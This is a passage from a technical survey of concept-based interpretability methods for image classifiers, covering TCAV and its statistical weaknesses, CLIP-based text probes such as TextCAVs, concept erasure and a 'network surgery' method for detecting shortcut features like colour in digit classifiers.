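Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. If the three positive values were all 0.001, the score would still be 0.75, but the average sensitivity would drop from 0.175 to about −0.2. Kim and colleagues note that the score reflects only how often the concept helps, and that one could use a measure that includes the size of the sensitivities.

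Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for a software library, reports both kinds of measure for 50 zebra photographs. The tutorial trains one CAV for "striped" against each of two sets of random images. In one middle layer of GoogLeNet, the score was 1.0 with both sets, but the combined size of the sensitivities was 2.20 with the first set and 1.08 with the second. (The tutorial averages gradients along a path instead of taking them at a single point, so its sensitivities differ slightly from the formula above.)

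A score near 1 suggests that the concept mostly raises the logit, and a score near 0.5 suggests that its effect has no consistent direction. Scores near 0 are harder to interpret because zero and negative sensitivities count alike, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV*. A concept that never affects the logit therefore gets the same score as one that always lowers it.

The TCAV score also covers only one class at a time. Suppose a step along "striped" raises the zebra logit by 0.6 and the tiger logit by 0.9 in every image. The TCAV score for zebras is then 1, even though the step makes "tiger" more likely relative to "zebra".

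### Why the last layer gives only 0 or 1

Because the last layer computes each logit from the final activation $h$ as $w_k \cdot h + b_k$, the gradient with respect to $h$ is $w_k$ for every image, and so

$$S_k(x) = w_k \cdot v \quad \text{for all } x.$$

All images of class $k$ have the same sensitivity, $w_k \cdot v$, so the TCAV score is 1 if this product is positive and 0 otherwise. With the CAV (0.6, 0.8), a class with weights (1, 0) scores 1 and a class with weights (0, −1) scores 0. Because the score depends only on the sign of the product, a class whose product is 0.0001 also scores 1.

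A perfect score at this layer therefore doesn't indicate a strong effect, because about half of all random directions would also produce one. The product $w_k \cdot v$ is more informative, since users can at least rank concepts by it. It also needs no images of the class, and *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) uses this property for CAVs made from text. The TCAV score can vary between images only at an earlier layer that is separated from the logits by a nonlinear step.

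### Testing a concept against chance

Since random photographs also yield a CAV, any set of images produces some TCAV score. Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless ones by training the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with the same concept images but a different set of random images. If the runs give an average score $\bar{T}$ with standard deviation $d$ over $m$ runs, then

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{d / \sqrt{m}}$$

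measures how far the average lies from 0.5 relative to its expected error. The team rejects a CAV unless a two-sided t-test rules out an average of 0.5. They halve the usual threshold for the p-value because they test two hypotheses, a precaution known as the Bonferroni correction.

The test ruled out some misleading scores. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras, but its CAVs failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important texture for zebras.

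However, a concept can pass this test with only a small effect. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, an average score of 0.52 gives $t \approx 4.5$, well past the usual cut-off of about 2, although the concept helps in barely more than half of the images. The runs also share their concept images. If most of the striped photographs show fabric, all 500 CAVs will reflect fabric as well as stripes, and the scores will agree partly because of that shared bias.

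Other versions compare the concept's scores with scores from random directions. Captum's tutorial trains "striped" against four random sets, then trains random sets against each other as a control. In the first comparison, the striped and random scores come from the same linear classifiers. Each binary classifier has only one normal, so the random direction is the striped one reversed, and a striped score of 0.98 comes with a random score of 0.02. Comparing these scores adds no evidence beyond a test against 0.5, but makes $t$ larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The control comparison is still useful because it shows what the same procedure gives when there is no concept to find.

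### How stable the score is

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how much the result depends on the random images. Their proofs and experiments show that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images, and the variance of each image's sensitivity falls with it. But the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as $N$ grows.

They attribute this to borderline images, whose gradients are almost perpendicular to the CAV. In the toy layer, an image with gradient (0.8, −0.6) has a sensitivity of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The slightest tilt in the CAV makes the sensitivity positive or negative, so the image counts as 1 or 0. Using more random images reduces the tilt but does not make the sign of the sensitivity more predictable. A user may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so reach opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters.

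Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting a fixed stock of random images into several modest sets, computing a score with each, and averaging the scores. In a test with 2,000 random images, the variance of the average fell as they increased the number of sets.

Schnoor and colleagues dispute this advice because smaller sets make each CAV noisier. They model an image's estimated sensitivity as normally distributed around a true value $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ is the total number of images used to compute the CAV. The probability that a single CAV gives a positive sensitivity is then $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Splitting the images into $s$ sets replaces $N$ with $N/s$. For one image and four sets, their formulas give the following values.

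| True influence of the concept | One CAV: mean score | One CAV: variance | Average of four CAVs: mean score | Average of four CAVs: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma = 0$) | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Clearly positive ($\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma = 2$) | 0.98 | 0.022 | 0.84 | 0.033 |

Splitting makes the score vary much less for a concept with no influence, but for a concept with a clear influence it increases the variance and pulls the score towards 0.5. Both teams can therefore be right, depending on how many borderline images a class contains.

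Schnoor and colleagues propose training one CAV on all the images and replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve. They divide each sensitivity $S$ by its estimated standard deviation $\tau$ and average $\Phi(S/\tau)$ over the class, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An image with $S/\tau = 0.2$ contributes 0.58 instead of 1, and one with $S/\tau = 2$ contributes 0.98. Under their model, with no prior preference for either sign, each contribution is the probability that the concept's true influence on that image is positive. A flatter version of the curve reproduces the average of the multi-run method with roughly a third less variance.

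The smooth score still doesn't measure the strength of an effect. As the number of images grows, $\tau$ shrinks, and any nonzero influence eventually contributes a value close to 0 or 1. The score reflects confidence about the direction of an influence, so it is useful for deciding whether a concept matters at all but not for comparing two concepts that clearly do.

### Fire engines, zebras and aprons

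Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They found that red was important to the fire engine class, stripes to the zebra class, and Siberian huskies to the dogsled class. The concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons, and a racial concept was highly relevant to ping-pong balls. For dumbbells, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough for TCAV to identify arms as important. This agreed with earlier pictures generated from a network, which showed dumbbells with an arm attached.

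Many of these experiments used relative CAVs, for which the user replaces the random images with images of related concepts, for instance dotted and meshed textures when the concept is "striped". The resulting direction separates stripes from those textures. This helps distinguish related concepts, whose ordinary CAVs often point in similar directions. However, the score then depends on which comparison concepts the user picked.

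The TCAV team treated the high scores for red in fire engines and stripes in zebras as confirmation of common sense, but the two results have different implications for shortcuts. Stripes are arguably a core feature of zebras, whereas a fire engine painted white is still a fire engine, so red is a candidate shortcut. The scores alone don't show this difference, and recognising it requires knowing what defines the class. Arms in dumbbell images are an easier case, because an arm isn't part of a dumbbell.

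The racial concept had a stronger effect in layers near the output, while stripes already influenced the zebra score in earlier layers. A user who tests only one layer may miss a concept whose effect appears in another.

The team also probed a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The network often rated grade 1 eyes as grade 2, so the probe result matched a known error. This match is more persuasive than agreement with common sense, because the errors provide a check that doesn't depend on the probe.

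### Captions planted in the images

For a stricter check, Kim and colleagues added a shortcut to images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers by writing a caption at the bottom of each. In one version of the dataset, every caption was the correct class name. In the others, they replaced some or all of the captions with random words, such as "rabbit" on a picture of a cab. They trained four networks, each on a version with a different share of replaced captions.

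A network could learn from the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, the team tested each network on images without captions. Accuracy would stay high if the network had learned to use the picture and collapse if it had depended on the caption. They then made one CAV for the picture, from images of the class, and another for the caption, from captioned images in which they had randomly shuffled every pixel outside the caption.

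For cabs, all four networks did well without captions and had high TCAV scores for the picture, even the network whose captions were always right. A perfectly reliable shortcut therefore doesn't necessarily displace the core feature. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture both rose as the captions became less reliable, so the probe tracked differences in how the networks behaved.

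Like cue suppression, the check cannot show whether a network would follow a misleading cue, so captions naming the wrong class would have made the check stronger. The sample is also small, with only three classes and four networks. A printed word is an unusually distinct cue, and concepts such as "red" or "furry" may be harder to isolate with example images.

### What people read from saliency maps

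Kim and colleagues also used these networks to test saliency maps. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed each person maps from one of two networks, one trained with correct captions and the other with random ones. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two saliency methods. In each task, they looked at four images with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10. They also rated their confidence.

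People identified the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The two methods' maps never both conveyed the right answer in the same case.

The conditions favoured saliency maps because the caption and the object occupied different parts of the image. A map could in principle have separated them, which it cannot do for the colour and shape of one digit. The study compared people's readings of the maps with a number that the researchers computed. Nobody in the study saw TCAV scores, so the result doesn't show that people understand TCAV better than saliency maps.

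### Taking a larger step

Sensitivity describes the effect of an infinitely small step along the CAV, and a network with ReLUs can respond quite differently to a larger step. Suppose a number $a$ in some layer measures stripes and the zebra logit is $\text{ReLU}(a - 1)$. For an image with $a = 0.5$, the logit and its slope are both 0, so TCAV counts the image as one where stripes do not raise the logit. But raising $a$ by 1 would raise the logit to 0.5.

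Robust CAV, a variant from 2021, takes such a larger step. It computes a concept gradient, the direction that most increases the output of the concept classifier, moves the activation along it, and measures the effect on the prediction. If the concept classifier is linear, the gradient points along the CAV, and a step of size $\eta$ changes the logit by

$$z_k(a + \eta v) - z_k(a).$$

In the example, this gives 0.5 for $\eta = 1$. At a linear last layer, it gives $\eta\, w_k \cdot v$ for every image, so a larger step doesn't solve the problem described above. The step size is also a compromise, since a very small step reproduces the derivative and a very large one can produce activations that no real image would.

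According to its developers, Robust CAV is more accurate than earlier CAV methods on individual images and more reliable across whole datasets. It also uses a stricter significance test. To compare probes, the developers built two datasets with accompanying measures, designed to test whether a probe helps people debug a classifier and whether it can detect a general tendency, such as a preference for texture over shape.

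Adding more of a concept can still fail to reveal that a classifier relies on it. Suppose the zebra logit rises from 0 to 1 as $a$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, and a typical zebra photograph has $a = 3$. The derivative there is zero and a step towards more stripes changes nothing, so both methods would show no effect, even though reducing $a$ to 0 would lower the logit from 1 to 0. A stripe detector is most likely to have reached its limit in photographs of zebras, so it makes sense to step away from the concept as well as towards it.

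## Concept directions written as text

Training a concept activation vector requires a new set of photographs for each concept. CLIP can turn a phrase such as "red" into a vector almost instantly, but that vector lies in CLIP's own space, which other classifiers don't share. A ResNet-50 represents an image with 2,048 numbers and CLIP's ViT-B/16 version uses 512, with no obvious correspondence between the numbers in the two lists. A text probe, which takes its direction from a word or phrase, therefore needs a way to convert one kind of vector into the other.

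### Mapping a classifier into CLIP's space

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, showed that a linear map does this surprisingly well. They passed the same photographs through a classifier and through CLIP's image encoder, which gave each image a classifier activation $a_i$ and a CLIP vector $I_i$. They then looked for the matrix $W$ and offset $b$ that minimise

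$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert W a_i + b - I_i \rVert^2.$$

Fitting $W$ is linear regression, and it leaves both networks unchanged. For a ResNet-50, $W$ has about a million entries. The photographs don't need captions or labels, because CLIP's image vectors serve as the targets. The team used the ImageNet training images. When they mapped classifiers to another vision network instead of CLIP, a random fifth of those images, about 256,000, was roughly enough to reach the target network's accuracy.

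The map is linear so that it changes the meaning of the activations as little as possible. A more flexible map could learn to recognise concepts by itself, and the probe would then describe the map instead of the classifier. A linear map can still mislead, though. If most cows in the photographs stand on grass, the fitted map will add some of CLIP's "grass" to any activation that indicates a cow, even if the classifier has no separate information about grass.

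### From a phrase to a score

Once the map exists, CLIP's text encoder turns a phrase into a vector $T$, and the probe's score for an image is the cosine similarity of $Wa + b$ and $T$. Moayeri and colleagues used the prompt "a swatch of the color red" for colours, "a photo of something with banded texture" for textures and "a diagram of the shape circle" for shapes. For most other concepts, they put the concept's name into seven standard templates, such as "art of the …", and averaged the resulting vectors. For a setting such as "in a tree", they also averaged over the names of all ImageNet classes, so that the vector wouldn't favour one kind of object. Adding a new concept takes seconds and needs no further training.

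Users can then sort images by their scores. The phrase "red food" brought up the American lobster class, where uncooked lobsters scored lowest. At least in this example, the score therefore followed colour among images of the same animal.

### How much meaning the map preserves

For ordinary ResNets, the map predicted an average of 67% of the variation in CLIP's image vectors. Classification from the mapped vectors was 80% as accurate as classification from CLIP's own. The map therefore loses a good deal of information, and a low score for a concept may mean that the map has lost it.

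Moayeri and colleagues also tested whether the mapped vectors could classify images by comparison with phrases alone. Vision transformers trained on ImageNet without labels sorted images into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy. ImageNet networks did far better than guessing on colours, textures and shapes, and most beat CLIP on colour.

The colour result is weaker than it sounds. The test used 11 uniform patches, one per colour, so a single answer changes the score by nine points. The team also tested 28 attributes on photographs from ten classes. The average area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it, was 0.80. Results were best for parts of objects and least reliable for colours. In a photograph, unlike in a uniform patch, everything else in the picture can also affect the score for an object's colour.

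Digits were harder still, and most networks barely beat guessing at matching images of digits to phrases such as "a photo of the digit 'five'". These networks were trained on photographs, and one trained on digits might do better. But anyone probing a classifier of red 5s and green 8s should check that the digit phrases work as well as the colour phrases before comparing digit and colour scores.

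The team also tried training the map to classify ImageNet images by their class names, instead of predicting CLIP's image vectors. Accuracy rose by about 5% on tasks related to ImageNet and fell by about 11% on unrelated ones, which included hair colour, textures, colours and shapes. A map trained this way only has to separate the classes, so it can discard information that doesn't help. That makes it a poor choice for finding shortcuts, because it may discard the cue the user wants to test.

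### Carrying text into the classifier's space

TextCAVs, by Nicolson and colleagues, works in the opposite direction, mapping the text vector into the classifier's activation space. Moayeri and colleagues had tried this for comparing images with phrases and found it less effective, possibly because CLIP's vectors have fewer dimensions. A linear map from CLIP to an ordinary ResNet predicted only 42% of the variation in the ResNet's activations. Because CLIP's vectors have 512 dimensions, the map's outputs can also vary along at most 512 independent directions in the ResNet's 2,048-dimensional space. The advantage is that this mapping produces a CAV, which users can combine with the gradient of a class.

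A classifier cannot process text, so there is no correct activation for a phrase that the map could learn to predict. Nicolson and colleagues therefore train two maps on images, $P$ from CLIP to the classifier and $Q$ back again, with the loss

$$\lVert P(I) - a \rVert^2 + \lVert Q(a) - I \rVert^2.$$

They add a cycle loss, which penalises vectors that change on a round trip. For a text vector it is

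$$\lVert Q(P(T)) - T \rVert,$$

and they apply the same penalty to both kinds of image vector. The cycle loss helps to preserve the differences between phrases. It cannot ensure that $P(T)$ points towards the activations of images that show the concept, because a text vector could land somewhere else and still return correctly.

The vector $v = P(T)$ replaces an ordinary CAV. The team works at the last layer, where the sensitivity is $w_k \cdot v$ for every image.

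The ranking of concepts is easier to interpret than the sign of any one concept's sensitivity. CLIP's text vectors lie in a separate region from its image vectors, so they all share a component that adds about the same amount to every concept's sensitivity for a given class. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by subtracting the average vector from the image vectors and the text vectors.

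### Encoded or used

Similarity shows that a concept is present in an image's representation, and the gradient shows that the class score responds to that concept. The two can disagree because similarity depends only on the layers up to the activation, while the gradient depends on how the later layers use it.

Suppose an encoder produces two numbers for each image. The first rises with the amount of red in the image, and the second with how visible a ladder is. The direction for "red" is $v = (1, 0)$. Two classifiers share this encoder but have different weights for the class "fire engine". The ladder classifier's weights are (0, 2), and the colour classifier's are (2, 0). The table compares them on a red fire engine and a white one.

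| Image | Activation | Similarity to "red" | Ladder classifier: sensitivity to red | Ladder classifier: logit | Colour classifier: sensitivity to red | Colour classifier: logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red fire engine | (4, 3) | 0.8 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| White fire engine | (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

On the red fire engine, similarity to red is 0.8 for both classifiers, although the ladder classifier ignores colour. On the white one, similarity is 0, but the colour classifier's sensitivity to red is still 2, and it loses its entire logit because red is missing. A user needs both similarity and sensitivity to explain a single prediction. In the colour classifier, red contributes $(a \cdot v)(w \cdot v) = 4 \times 2 = 8$ to the logit of the red fire engine and $0 \times 2 = 0$ to that of the white one.

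Similarity is thus better suited to describing images than to diagnosing a classifier. Moayeri and colleagues used it to compare ImageNet with photographs taken in people's homes. They also built a new classifier, a linear layer that receives only 28 attribute similarity scores computed from a ResNet-50's activations. It reached 93.8% accuracy on ten classes. It labelled one truck under a blue sky as a ship, and the score for "blue" raised "ship" relative to "truck" more than any other score did. This explanation is exact for the new classifier, but the original ResNet-50 may not use blue in the same way.

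A positive gradient doesn't prove that the classifier uses the named concept either, because the direction may also represent other concepts. If CLIP mapped "red" to (0.8, 0.6) because captions often mention red together with fire engines, the ladder classifier would have a sensitivity of 1.2 to "red". *CHOQOLATE* (2026) notes that CLIP can also score an absent concept about as highly as a present one when the scene suggests it.

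### Tests on natural images

Nicolson and colleagues first applied TextCAVs to an ordinary ResNet-50. They trained the maps on 20% of ImageNet and asked a language model to list the parts of each class, its broader categories and the things commonly seen around it. The concepts with the highest sensitivity for "bullfrog" were frogs, toads and turtles, and those for "bucket" included crab buckets, a diaper pail and a watering can. The lists are sensible but reveal little about shortcuts. Names of similar objects may match a class's weights better than the name of any colour or setting, even when the setting affects the classifier's prediction.

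A competition provided a harder test because the organisers knew the answers. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with 16 planted triggers, each of which makes it report an unrelated class. Four were secret everyday objects: a spoon triggered "lawn mower", a carrot triggered "drum", a chair triggered "coho salmon" and a potted plant triggered "punching bag". These triggers worked on only 18% to 40% of images, but TextCAVs named all four. One of the other four entries, which generated pictures of likely triggers, also identified them all.

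To isolate the triggers, the TextCAVs entry compared the network with a clean one and ranked concepts by the difference in sensitivity. This removes everything that both networks have learned. A developer looking for an ordinary shortcut seldom has a clean network, and a second network trained on the same photographs would probably share the shortcut, so the subtraction would remove it too.

Four of the other triggers were styles, such as elephant skin or wood grain, that style transfer spread over the picture. They worked on 82% to 100% of images, far more often than the secret objects, but people had trouble identifying them with any of the methods. Casper and colleagues suggest that current techniques may be bad at interpreting styles, or that the people who judged the results could not recognise the styles. The competition therefore supports using text probes for objects more than for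 textures.

### A planted bias in chest X-rays

Nicolson and colleagues also planted a shortcut in MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays with written reports. They removed every patient who had a collapsed lung (atelectasis) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so every patient with atelectasis left in the training data also had a device. They trained one ResNet-50 on the full data and another on the biased data, both to recognise four conditions and normal X-rays. For the probe they used BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, and 5,000 sentences from the reports.

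For atelectasis, the biased network had an AUC of 0.68 on the ordinary test set, compared with 0.73 for the standard network. On a test set with the same bias as its training data, its AUC rose to 0.81. It had evidently learned to use the devices, which are easy to detect.

The team then ranked the sentences by sensitivity and judged whether each of the top 50 related to the class. The table gives the share that did.

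| Class | Standard network | Biased network |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Atelectasis | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the biased network, 44 of the top 50 sentences for atelectasis referred to support devices, compared with 13 in the standard network. The other classes changed little, which makes this result more convincing than a high count of device sentences alone.

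The 13 sentences in the standard network show how hard a single result is to interpret. They could reflect a weaker shortcut in the ordinary data or an error in the map. Nicolson and colleagues also mention noise in the gradient, but this seems less likely at the last layer, where the gradient is a fixed set of weights. The wording of the sentences could also be the cause. One of the highest-ranked mentioned both a catheter and atelectasis, so its vector mixes the two, and the sensitivity can't show which one the network responds to.

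### Words compared with example images

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) compared directions from text with directions from photographs in *LG-CAV*. For each of 468 concepts, they gave the ordinary CAV method ten images with the concept and ten without it, then measured how well each direction separated new images with the concept from images without it. For a ResNet-50, the ordinary CAVs were 71.3% accurate and the text directions from Text-to-Concept were 72.4% accurate, where guessing would give about 50%. A phrase therefore worked about as well as 20 photographs. CAVs improve with more images, so a larger, carefully chosen set of photographs probably still gives a better direction.

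Huang and colleagues' own method avoids a map between the two spaces. It adjusts a vector $v$ in the classifier's space until its similarities to the activations of 1,000 images match CLIP's similarities between those images and the phrase:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(\cos(v, a_i) - \cos(T, I_i)\bigr)^2.$$

Without further changes, this reached only 67.5%, because similarities in the two spaces have different averages and spreads. It reached 76.5% after the team rescaled CLIP's similarities, averaged several prompts and gave more weight to the most informative images. The method also used the 20 example photographs in this test, so the gain did not come from text alone. The method must be trained again for each concept.

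They also scored directions by how closely they matched the gradient of a related class, using a language model to pair concepts with classes. LG-CAV scored much higher than the other methods, but this measure is a poor guide for finding shortcuts. A network that identifies fire engines by their colour may respond little to "ladder", and an accurate "ladder" direction should then match the fire engine gradient poorly.

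Testing hundreds of concepts takes much less work with text than with photographs, and a user can easily follow up a suspicion by writing another phrase. Photographs give more control over what the direction means. To test colour, a user can show the same objects in red and in other colours, so that only colour separates the two sets. The meaning of a phrase depends on the captions CLIP was trained on. Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation, so a phrase such as "not indoors" may not work. Some cues, such as slow variations in brightness across a picture, are also hard to name.

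Moayeri and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by sorting existing images by how well they match a phrase, removing the mistakes by hand and training an ordinary CAV on the rest. Sorting can also supply test images that break the link between class and background. In classes usually photographed in snow, these were the images that scored lowest for "in snow".

### Erasing a concept

The gradient describes only a tiny step, so a more direct test of use is to remove the concept and see whether the prediction changes. Canizales and colleagues do this by mapping an activation into CLIP's space, removing the concepts of their choice and mapping the result back into the classifier. For a single concept with a direction $v$ of length 1, the simplest form of erasure is

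$$r = z - (z \cdot v)\,v,$$

where $z$ is the image's vector. Erasing "red" from the red fire engine in the example above turns (4, 3) into (0, 3). The ladder classifier's logit stays at 6, and the colour classifier's falls from 8 to 0.

With several concepts, the method searches for two kinds of minimal set. A sufficient set preserves the prediction when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased, and a contrastive set changes the prediction when it is erased. This search can reveal that either of two cues is enough for a prediction, even though erasing one at a time would have no effect. For some correctly classified ships, "harbour" was sufficient by itself, and for some deer, "forest" was. Both results suggest that a classifier could make these predictions from the background alone.

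Such an example is only a starting point for investigation, because an image can have many explanations. For car images classified by a ResNet-18, one search found an average of 548 sufficient sets per image. Canizales and colleagues therefore count how often each set recurs across many images. They also had to exclude images whose prediction changed after mapping into CLIP's space and back, even with nothing erased, so the results cover only images whose predictions the maps preserve.

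### Describing single neurons

A concept direction usually mixes many of the numbers in an activation. Other methods look for words that describe what a single neuron responds to, where a neuron is one of those numbers or one filter's responses. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) traces this work back to Network Dissection, which needed images with labelled concepts. CLIP-Dissect works without these labels by using CLIP to match neurons with words, and Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to write longer descriptions.

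Many of these methods describe a neuron using only the images that activate it most. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) argues that this can produce a meaningless description when the neuron has no clear function. The method therefore adds a check that the description matches the neuron's behaviour.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) generates new images to find what a neuron responds to, instead of relying on an existing collection. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws it, and the neuron's response guides the next proposal. The loop needs no fixed list of words and no gradients. Its record of attempts can also show that a neuron responds to several unrelated things, which a single label would hide.

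A correct description of a neuron tells us what it encodes, but not how much it affects the classifier's output. This effect is easy to calculate at the last layer, where a neuron for grass with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 for "cow" adds 1.5 to the cow logit. In earlier layers, researchers can set the neuron to zero and measure the change in the output, although the change may be small if other neurons carry the same information.

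## Testing a classifier with captions inside CLIP

The text probes described so far convert vectors between a classifier and CLIP but leave both networks unchanged. Koller and colleagues instead modify CLIP, in a procedure they call network surgery. They copied some internal responses of the ResNet-50 that had learned to separate red 5s from green 8s into CLIP's image encoder, then checked which captions became more similar to the images. They conclude that the classifier relies on colour if captions about colour gain the most similarity, and on shape if captions about shape do.

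### Matching and replacing activation maps

An activation map is the grid of one filter's responses to an image. The classifier's 49 convolutional layers produced 22,720 maps per image. CLIP's image encoder was a modified ResNet with 51 convolutional layers. The two networks were trained separately, so their maps were not in matching order, and the team had to find pairs with similar responses.

They ran the training images through both networks and recorded the maps. When two maps differed in size, they enlarged the smaller one by interpolating between neighbouring values. They also standardised each map,

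$$N_i = \frac{A_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of map $A_i$ over the training images. The match between map $i$ of the classifier ($S$) and map $j$ of CLIP ($C$) is their correlation over $B$ images and $W \times H$ positions:

$$Z_{ij} = \frac{1}{B\,W\,H} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \sum_{w=1}^{W} \sum_{h=1}^{H} N^S_{i,bwh}\, N^C_{j,bwh}.$$

A value of 1 means that the two maps rise and fall together, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The team computed this for 22,720 × 3,840 pairs, about 87 million, and picked the largest values. Each chosen classifier map then replaced its CLIP partner, after rescaling to the partner's usual range:

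$$A^X_j = N^S_i\, \sigma^C_j + \mu^C_j.$$

Suppose a classifier map has the responses (0, 0, 4, 4) at four positions and a CLIP map has (10, 12, 18, 20). The classifier map standardises to (−1, −1, 1, 1). The CLIP map has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of about 4.12, and the correlation between the two maps is 0.97. Scaling the standardised classifier map to CLIP's mean and standard deviation gives a replacement of about (10.9, 10.9, 19.1, 19.1), which has the classifier's pattern in CLIP's usual range.

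### Why only four layers

CLIP's text encoder learned to match vectors from CLIP's own image encoder. If the team replaced too many of the image encoder's maps, its vectors would no longer correspond to any caption, and if they replaced too few, they would learn little about the classifier. As a compromise, they considered every map in the classifier but replaced maps only in the last convolutional layer of each of stages 2 to 5 of CLIP's image encoder. (A stage is a run of layers whose maps have the same size.) These four layers have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 filters, which gives the 3,840 maps.

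Koller and colleagues left CLIP's first stage unchanged because both networks detect similar simple patterns there, and because captions usually describe high-level content. The second reason doesn't suit this experiment well, since red is a very simple property. With the first stage unchanged, CLIP's own early colour detectors stay in place whichever classifier they insert.

Some of CLIP's later processing also remains. Each block in a ResNet adds its input to the output of its last convolution. If the team replaced only that output, the block's input was still added to the replacement, and the final image vector would mix the two networks in unknown proportions.

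### Scoring the captions

The four captions describe the digit's shape or its colour, and each can be correct or incorrect for a given image. The team compared cosine similarities before and after the surgery. If $I$ is the image vector from the original CLIP and $I'$ the one from the altered version, the change for a caption with vector $T$ is

$$\Delta(T) = \cos(I', T) - \cos(I, T).$$

They then added up the results for the two concepts, colour and shape, over the whole test set.

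The subtraction is meant to remove preferences that CLIP had before the surgery. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found a shape bias even in CLIP models with convolutional encoders. The strength of the bias varied, with values of 0.54 and 0.63 for two CLIP vision transformers trained on the same data. CLIP's colour judgements are also uneven. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) tested it on coloured shapes against black, white or grey backgrounds. CLIP named the background's colour correctly only 5% of the time and otherwise gave the shape's colour.

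For example, suppose that the surgery raises a red 5's similarity to "red" from 0.20 to 0.24 and lowers its similarity to "five" from 0.28 to 0.25. "Five" still has the higher score, but the shift towards "red" suggests that the classifier relies on colour.

However, subtraction can also create a false result. If the surgery only damaged the image vector, so that both captions scored 0.20, "red" would be unchanged and "five" would have lost 0.08. Colour would appear to dominate even though the damaged vector contained no information about the classifier. Colour may also survive damage better than shape, since Hermann and Lampinen could recover it even from untrained networks.

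### Colour first, then shape

Colour was the dominant concept for the biased classifier. When the team repeated the surgery with the classifier retrained on greyscale digits, shape dominated. They chart the results and call them statistically significant, but describe no significance test. They also used only one classifier of each kind, so even a large number of test images can't show how much the result would vary between classifiers.

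They argue that with perfect surgery, the biased classifier would score 100% for colour and 0% for shape. They attribute the shortfall to having transferred only 3,840 of the classifier's 22,720 maps, or 16.9%. The true share may be lower, because they don't rule out using one classifier map to replace several CLIP maps.

The colour captions should have scored zero for the greyscale classifier, but they didn't. Koller and colleagues attribute this to the greyscale images still having red, green and blue channels, with identical values, and to CLIP being imperfect. CLIP's preference for colour words could also contribute. *Color in Visual-Language Models* found that CLIP tends to choose names of actual colours over black, white and grey, and none of the four captions names grey as the colour.

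The comparison between the classifiers has a more serious flaw, because the images changed along with the classifier. In the greyscale run, CLIP also received grey digits, so the colour captions had little to match. The shift from colour to shape might have appeared even if the team had inserted the same classifier both times. It would be fairer to train the second classifier on digits with random colours, then test both classifiers on the same coloured images.

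The surgery also leaves out the classifier's final layer, so it would give the same result for the ladder and colour classifiers in the fire engine example, which differ only in that layer. The method can suggest what an encoder represents strongly, but Koller and colleagues claim more, that it identifies the concept that contributes most to the prediction. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2026) makes a similar objection to methods that compare a classifier's overall image features with text. Its method finds the neurons that contribute to a prediction and emphasises their features before mapping the result into CLIP's space.

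### What matching by correlation selects

Matching by correlation favours features that CLIP already has, because a classifier map is chosen for its resemblance to a CLIP map. If the resemblance is perfect, the replacement is identical to the original and the surgery changes nothing. For standardised maps with correlation $Z$, the average squared change at each position is

$$2(1 - Z)\,\sigma^2,$$

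where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the CLIP map. At $Z = 0.97$ this is only 6% of the map's variance. At $Z = 0$ it is twice the variance, and CLIP receives a pattern unrelated to the one it lost. Good matches therefore reveal little about the classifier, and poor ones damage CLIP.

This may matter little for red and green, which CLIP surely represents, but it matters more for a cue such as slow variations in brightness. If no CLIP map responds to that cue, the classifier's detector for it will probably not be selected, and no caption will reveal it.

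The planted shortcut can also distort the matching. Every 5 in the training images is red, so a classifier map that responds to red strokes and a CLIP map that responds to the strokes of a 5 would have a correlation of 1. The team could then replace a shape detector with a colour detector, and the later layers of CLIP would use its response as evidence of a 5. If the colours are random and the strokes cover a fifth of each image, the correlation between the same two maps falls to 0.44. Random colours would make the matching safer, but many maps would still correlate simply because they respond to strokes and not to the black background.

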